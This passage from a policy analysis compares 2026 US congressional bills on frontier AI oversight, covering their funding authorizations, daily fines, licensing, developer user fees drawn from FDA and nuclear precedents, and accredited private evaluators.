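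A charter can also restrict the center. Representative Ted Lieu's *American Leadership in AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, April 2026) would establish the center only "subject to the availability of appropriations" and end it after six years. It would not give NIST's director any new enforcement power or require any company to share data. It would also bar every federal, state and local agency from using what a company shares with the center to regulate that company. That clause would reassure wary developers, but it could also stop a regulator from acting on a danger that evaluators had found. More helpfully, the bill would require confidential channels for reporting breaches of scientific integrity, which staff could use if they saw an official alter a finding.

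In June, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a much larger discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would give the Commerce Secretary 60 days to establish the center and another three months to appoint a director. The center could also pay technical experts more than the main federal pay scale allows, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office.

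### Why an authorization is not money

The proposals differ widely on how much the center should be allowed to receive.

| Proposal | Authorized amount | Fiscal years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieu's bill, April 2026 | $10 million | 2027 only | $10 million |
| House Science Committee bill, June 2026 | $20 million a year | 2027 to 2032 | $120 million |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | $100 million a year, plus fees | 2027 to 2029 | $300 million, plus fees |

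These sums are only authorizations, so signing the bill would not give the center any money. The center would still have only what Congress appropriates, currently about $11 million a year.

Congress can appropriate far less than it authorizes. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorized about $15.6 billion for the National Science Foundation in fiscal 2024, but Congress appropriated about $9.1 billion, or 58%. At the same rate, a $20 million authorization would bring the center $11.6 million, hardly more than it has now.

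An authorization still helps a program compete for annual appropriations. House rules discourage spending on programs that no statute authorizes, although members often waive them, and supporters can point to a figure that Congress has already endorsed. But a low figure can become an informal ceiling. Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could yet know exactly how much the center needed. He also offered and withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on the number of technical experts the center could hire. Committee chairman Brian Babin supported a higher figure but wanted to settle it later, in a way that did not "undermine future progress on the bill."

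If appropriators provided the full $20 million, it would pay for 44 employees at the earlier estimate of $454,000 each, roughly doubling the center's staff.

### Three bills that would create duties

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would put legal duties on frontier developers. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

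| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers must do | Submit to outside verification, without binding federal safety standards | Get approval before releasing an advanced model | Meet federal safety standards and accept testing before internal or external use |
| Who tests | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
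| How officials can block a model | Order from the regulator | Refusal of approval | Order from the Commerce Secretary |
| Sponsors | Trahan, a Democrat | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Two Democrats and one Republican |
| Position in early December 2026 | Revised text published | Introduced December 3 | Discussion draft published December 2 |

#### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act began as the oversight portion of the Great American AI Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Obernolte and Trahan introduced it on July 23 as H.R. 9925. The July version divided developers by size, according to Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act is Congress's best*. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents. Large developers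 would also need an outsider to certify that they followed their own safety frameworks. Only the very largest would need a licensed organization to judge whether those frameworks were good enough.

That last review would go beyond California's law, which holds a company to whatever framework it writes. But the July text gave reviewers a loose standard. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) accepts risk mitigation if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer could justify a greater chance of disaster by forecasting enormous medical or economic benefits.

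The July bill's emergency power was more carefully designed. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could then request a fast hearing, where the Secretary had to justify the order, and could take the case to the federal court in Washington, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Congress would receive a copy of each order. No federal official could use any other power to restrict a frontier model on the same grounds.

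Under those rules, Lutnick could not have used an export letter to address an imminent catastrophic risk from Anthropic's Fable 5, and the company would have had a hearing. But an official who gave a different reason, such as Chinese access to the model, could still have used export law.

#### The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November. The outline includes safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Jacobs described it as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. Targeted News Service reported that the draft text followed two weeks later.

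The draft even covers models that a company uses only internally. Hashim and colleagues point out that the draft would also let the center limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require people to supervise AI research. The center could therefore forbid a company from handing that research over entirely to its models.

Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Liability could work even if the regulator never gets enough staff, because a victim such as Hugging Face could sue. It does less to prevent harm too large for a company to pay for.

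The draft's main weakness is its timetable. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would start after 18 months. A bill signed in June 2027 would therefore have little effect on routine testing until December 2028, a month after the next presidential election.

Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3 according to Targeted News Service, would create a licensing system for advanced models. He had argued in September for independent monitors inside AI companies. Schiff (2026) wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that only legislation could make these monitors "a requirement of all companies".

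#### Daily fines

Several bills would fine a company for each day a violation continues. The Great American AI Act draft allowed fines of up to $1 million a day. The July FRONTIER Act set a maximum of $10 million per violation per day for defying an emergency order and made willful defiance a crime. The AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to be able to shut their models down. It sets maximums of $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for ignoring a shutdown order, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from the Office of Rep. Lieu.

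The developer in the earlier deterrence example would save $48 million by skipping a seven-day test. If the violation lasted seven days and a fine were certain, the company would owe at most:

- $7 million at $1 million a day;
- $14 million at $2 million a day;
- $70 million at $10 million a day;
- $140 million at $20 million a day.

The two ordinary rates would not deter this company unless the violation lasted much longer. At $1 million a day, the fine would pass $48 million after 48 days. Lawmakers could make the lower rates a deterrent by specifying that the violation continues until the company completes the missing test.

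#### Who would do the work

A regulator with a new duty needs staff to license verifiers, read reports and decide when to block a model. The July FRONTIER Act gave most of this work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that a single line in the bill's definitions created the post, and that the rules were due within 180 days of enactment. If the president had signed such a bill on March 1, the rules would have been due on August 28, a month before regular funding could arrive with the next fiscal year. The new office would have had to borrow staff from other programs, quite possibly from the testing center.

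The Energy Department might be better equipped to test AI models. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the fall of 2025 would give the department 90 days to start testing models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Some of those tests would be classified, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department's national laboratories already have large computers and staff with security clearances. The laboratories would still need money for the tests, and companies would have another agency to deal with.

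#### The dispute over state laws

Preemption, the power of federal law to override state law, has divided supporters of regulation more than testing has. The Great American AI Act draft would have preempted, for three years, state laws aimed at the development of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but judged it harmful on balance because of its effect on state laws. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from industry and labor groups too.

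The July FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding new duties on catastrophic risk. Trahan's revised version would no longer override stronger state laws. Obernolte, who sponsored the July bill, has not formally signed on to the revision, but Trahan has said the two are still talking. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that senators negotiating a separate bill in September wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, but that their draft would have overridden state laws.

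A company that must obey strict state laws has more reason to want a federal law that replaces them. The three December proposals leave state laws in place, so they lack the concession most likely to win industry support and Republican votes. But they also avoid replacing existing state penalties with a federal regulator that Congress might not fund.

### Mandatory tests and the objections to licensing

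OpenAI has supported compulsory oversight more than once. It advocated licenses for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, and called for mandatory testing in June 2026. As with its request to California, the company may have had a commercial motive, but that does not make the proposal a bad one.

It is also hard to tell from a company's general support for regulation which bill it would accept. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make preventing a dangerous release legally harder than it is now.

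A test becomes a gate when a company must pass it before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a blueprint for mandatory assessments, argues that such a gate "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity." In the earlier illustration, there are 50 important models a year and the center can test 12 of them thoroughly. If all 50 needed a license, 38 would still be waiting at the end of the first year, and officials would come under pressure to approve models they had barely examined.

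Delay is only one objection to licensing. A large developer can pay for lawyers and wait months for approval more easily than a start-up can, so licensing may protect the companies it was meant to control. An official with the power to refuse a license can favor friends or punish critics, a serious concern after the Pentagon's unlawful treatment of Anthropic. Requiring a license to publish model weights might also raise free-speech claims, and American rules would not stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing its own.

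Supporters can reply that companies already face something close to licensing. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as formalizing the Trump administration's current approach. A published standard and a right of appeal would give a disfavored company more protection than it has under the White House's informal requests.

Lawmakers could reduce the backlog by making approval automatic unless officials object in time. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already does this for early drug trials, which a company may start 30 days after filing its application unless the agency puts the trial on hold. The rule keeps an understaffed agency from holding up every applicant, but such an agency will also miss more dangers. For AI, a short automatic deadline would suit most updates, and a longer review could be kept for models that cross a stated capability threshold.

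### Fees from the companies under oversight

A user fee would make the companies that create the work pay for it. Raising $100 million a year from developers that together earn $100 billion would take 0.1% of their revenue:

$100 million ÷ $100 billion = 0.001, or 0.1%

How the fee is divided among companies matters more than the total. If five developers shared the $100 million equally, each would pay $20 million, which is 0.04% of revenue for a company earning $50 billion but 4% for one earning $500 million. With a fee of 0.1% of revenue, those two companies would pay $50 million and $500,000. Congress would also have to decide which revenue counts. If the fee applied to total revenue, Google would pay it on its advertising business. Limiting the fee to AI revenue would invite disputes over how much of a search engine's or phone's sales came from AI.

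The Great American AI Act draft would have let the center collect fees from large frontier developers and from the private organizations that check them. It is the clearest federal proposal for such fees so far. Congress would need to state in the statute that the center may keep the fees, because officials generally have to hand any money they receive to the Treasury.

#### What drug fees changed

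Drug companies have paid the FDA for reviews since 1992. The fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million in fiscal 2026, and fees now cover roughly two-thirds of the agency's spending on human drugs. The FDA used the money to hire more reviewers, and the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001.

The FDA still depends on Congress despite the fees. Lawmakers must renew the program every five years, and the agency can spend the fees only as appropriations acts allow. During the shutdown in the fall of 2025, the FDA could not accept new applications that required a fee. The law also prevents Congress from replacing taxpayers' money entirely with fees, by letting the agency collect them only if its ordinary appropriation stays above a minimum. An AI fee would need the same protection, or appropriators could cut the center's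 appropriation by a dollar for each dollar it collected.

Evidence is mixed on whether fees led to capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. The FDA negotiates review deadlines with the industry before each renewal of the fee program. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later than comparable drugs approved at other times. FDA officials disputed the data, but Carpenter and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 2012 analysis. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster approvals under the program had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most about 56,000.

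Both findings can be correct, since a deadline may get good drugs to patients sooner and also lead reviewers to rush decisions on doubtful ones. The lesson for AI testing is to charge developers fees without letting them negotiate how long a test may take.

#### What nuclear fees changed

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission must recover nearly all of its budget, apart from some excluded activities, from the companies it licenses. Owners pay more than $5 million a year for each operating reactor, and applicants for new licenses pay roughly $300 an hour for staff time. Hourly charges discourage unfamiliar designs, which take longer to review, and in 2024 Congress ordered lower rates for applicants with advanced reactors. An organization that tested AI models and charged by the hour would likewise charge the most for the unfamiliar models it most needs to test.

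Congress still votes on the commission's budget every year. The fees mainly repay the Treasury, so they save taxpayers money but don't prevent late appropriations.

Critics of the commission often cite Davis-Besse, a reactor in Ohio. In late 2001 the commission's staff wanted it to shut down early for an inspection, but the agency let it run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid. The commission's inspector general concluded that the agency had made the decision largely to limit the owner's financial losses. The regulator gave too much weight to a company's costs, but the case is weak evidence against fees, because the owner would have owed its annual fee either way.

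Fees are more dangerous when a regulator depends heavily on one payer that can leave. American savings banks once paid for their own federal supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, and could switch to another by changing their charter. Washington Mutual supplied 12% to 15% of the office's revenue in the years before the bank collapsed in 2008, and Congress later abolished the office. AI developers could not easily switch to another federal regulator, but there are few of them. In the example above, the company earning $50 billion would pay half of the center's fee income. Congress could limit a large payer's influence by setting the fee by a formula that officials can't waive and keeping enough ordinary funding for the center to survive if that payer disputes its bill.

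### Funding that outlasts the fiscal year

Congress can also let an agency draw money every year without a new vote. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices lenders, gets its money from the Federal Reserve, up to a limit set in law. In May 2024 the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 against payday lenders who argued that this funding was not an appropriation under the Constitution. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that an appropriation is a law that identifies a source of public money and authorizes spending for stated purposes. The Constitution doesn't require Congress to vote again each year.

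Congress could therefore lawfully give the testing center standing funding, for example by letting it keep and spend up to $100 million a year in fees. Justice Samuel Alito warned in dissent that such arrangements let agencies escape the control of elected members of Congress, and many appropriators would probably agree.

Standing funding protects an agency from late appropriations votes, but not from a hostile majority in Congress or a director who does not want to spend. In February 2025 the bureau's acting director, Russell Vought, declined to request its next installment of money. That July, Congress cut the limit on its funding from 12% to 6.5% of a figure based on the Federal Reserve's 2009 expenses.

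Multi-year appropriations are a compromise. Congress already provides money for veterans' medical care a year early, so hospitals can plan and stay open during a shutdown. For the testing center, $100 million spread over five years would provide the same $20 million a year that the House committee's bill authorizes, and managers could promise a research team more than one year of funding. NIST's research money already carries over from year to year, so the benefit would be knowing future amounts in advance. If Congress provided the whole sum at once, budget rules would normally count all $100 million against one year's limit, leaving less for other programs in the bill.

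The executive branch can redirect even this money. The CHIPS and Science Act provided $50 billion over five years for Commerce Department semiconductor programs. In August 2025, Lutnick took back $7.4 billion that the Biden administration had committed to Natcast, a nonprofit set up to run chip research. None of the leading AI bills is known to include a standing or multi-year appropriation for the center, as distinct from a multi-year authorization.

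### Accredited private evaluators

Congress could instead require developers to hire government-licensed private evaluators. Under the draft Great American AI Act, the center would license the evaluators and could revoke a license for obsolete methods or a serious lack of independence. Large developers would have to give their evaluator enough access to company materials, and the evaluator would send its audits to the center. The center could also refer violations to the federal Attorney General or to participating states.

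Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, which promotes independent verification, argued in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that a "competitive market of independent verifiers" could keep up with the technology better than fixed rules. Private firms can pay industry salaries, which would ease the government's hiring problem. But competition can reward leniency if developers choose their own evaluators, much as savings banks could once choose their supervisor. The draft would also protect evaluators from lawsuits over losses caused by models they had audited, though a careless evaluator could still lose its license.

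The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, use industry fees to help pay for audits and assign an auditor to each audit. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported by Esther Duflo and colleagues in 2013, gives good reason to think that assigning auditors would help. Industrial plants there had to commission pollution audits. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked a sample of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely than ordinary ones to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants they audited cut pollution.

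AI audits would be harder to recheck than pollution readings, because they involve judgments about what a model might do in new conditions. Gujarat also had a supply of trained auditors, while few organizations can test a frontier model. Many of the specialists at those organizations have worked for the companies they would audit. A clearinghouse would need time to build a pool of auditors large enough for random assignment to make much difference.

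The federation's proposed fee is also "opt-in", so a developer that wants no independent audit could decline to pay. The fee would fit better with a law requiring audits than with the September accord. The federation favors private auditors partly because it thinks recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. But the government would directly oversee the federation's clearinghouse, so political pressure could still reach the auditors through accreditation and assignments.

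The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government testing might be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier laboratories. That seems right for tests involving classified information or the most dangerous capabilities. Private evaluators are better suited to checking, across many companies, whether staff followed a framework or protected model weights. The center would still need people to inspect those evaluators. The board that Congress created in 2002 to inspect the auditors of public companies found serious deficiencies in 39% of the audits it reviewed in 2024.

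### Matching repairs to failures

| Failure | Repair | What stays unsolved | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Commerce Secretary can recast or close the center | A statutory charter | Refusals and funding | House committee approved a bill unanimously in June |
| Developers may refuse a test | Mandatory testing or licensing | Enough staff to do the tests | MONITOR Act introduced; SAFE AI Act in draft |
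| Breaking a rule costs less than obeying it | Daily fines and liability for harm | Discovering and proving violations | In several bills and drafts |
| Officials can restrict one company without a published standard | An emergency power with a hearing and court review | Use of other laws for other stated reasons | In the July FRONTIER Act |
| The center has too little money | A larger appropriation or user fees | Influence of a few large payers | Fee power in the June discussion draft |
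| Congress provides the money late | Standing or multi-year funding | Officials who decline to spend it | Lawful, but in no leading AI bill |
| Companies choose their own auditors | Accreditation and neutral assignment | A shortage of qualified evaluators | Licensing in bills; assignment only proposed |
| Officials withhold test results | Permission to publish, or a legal duty to do so | Secrets that need protection | Officials could act without Congress |
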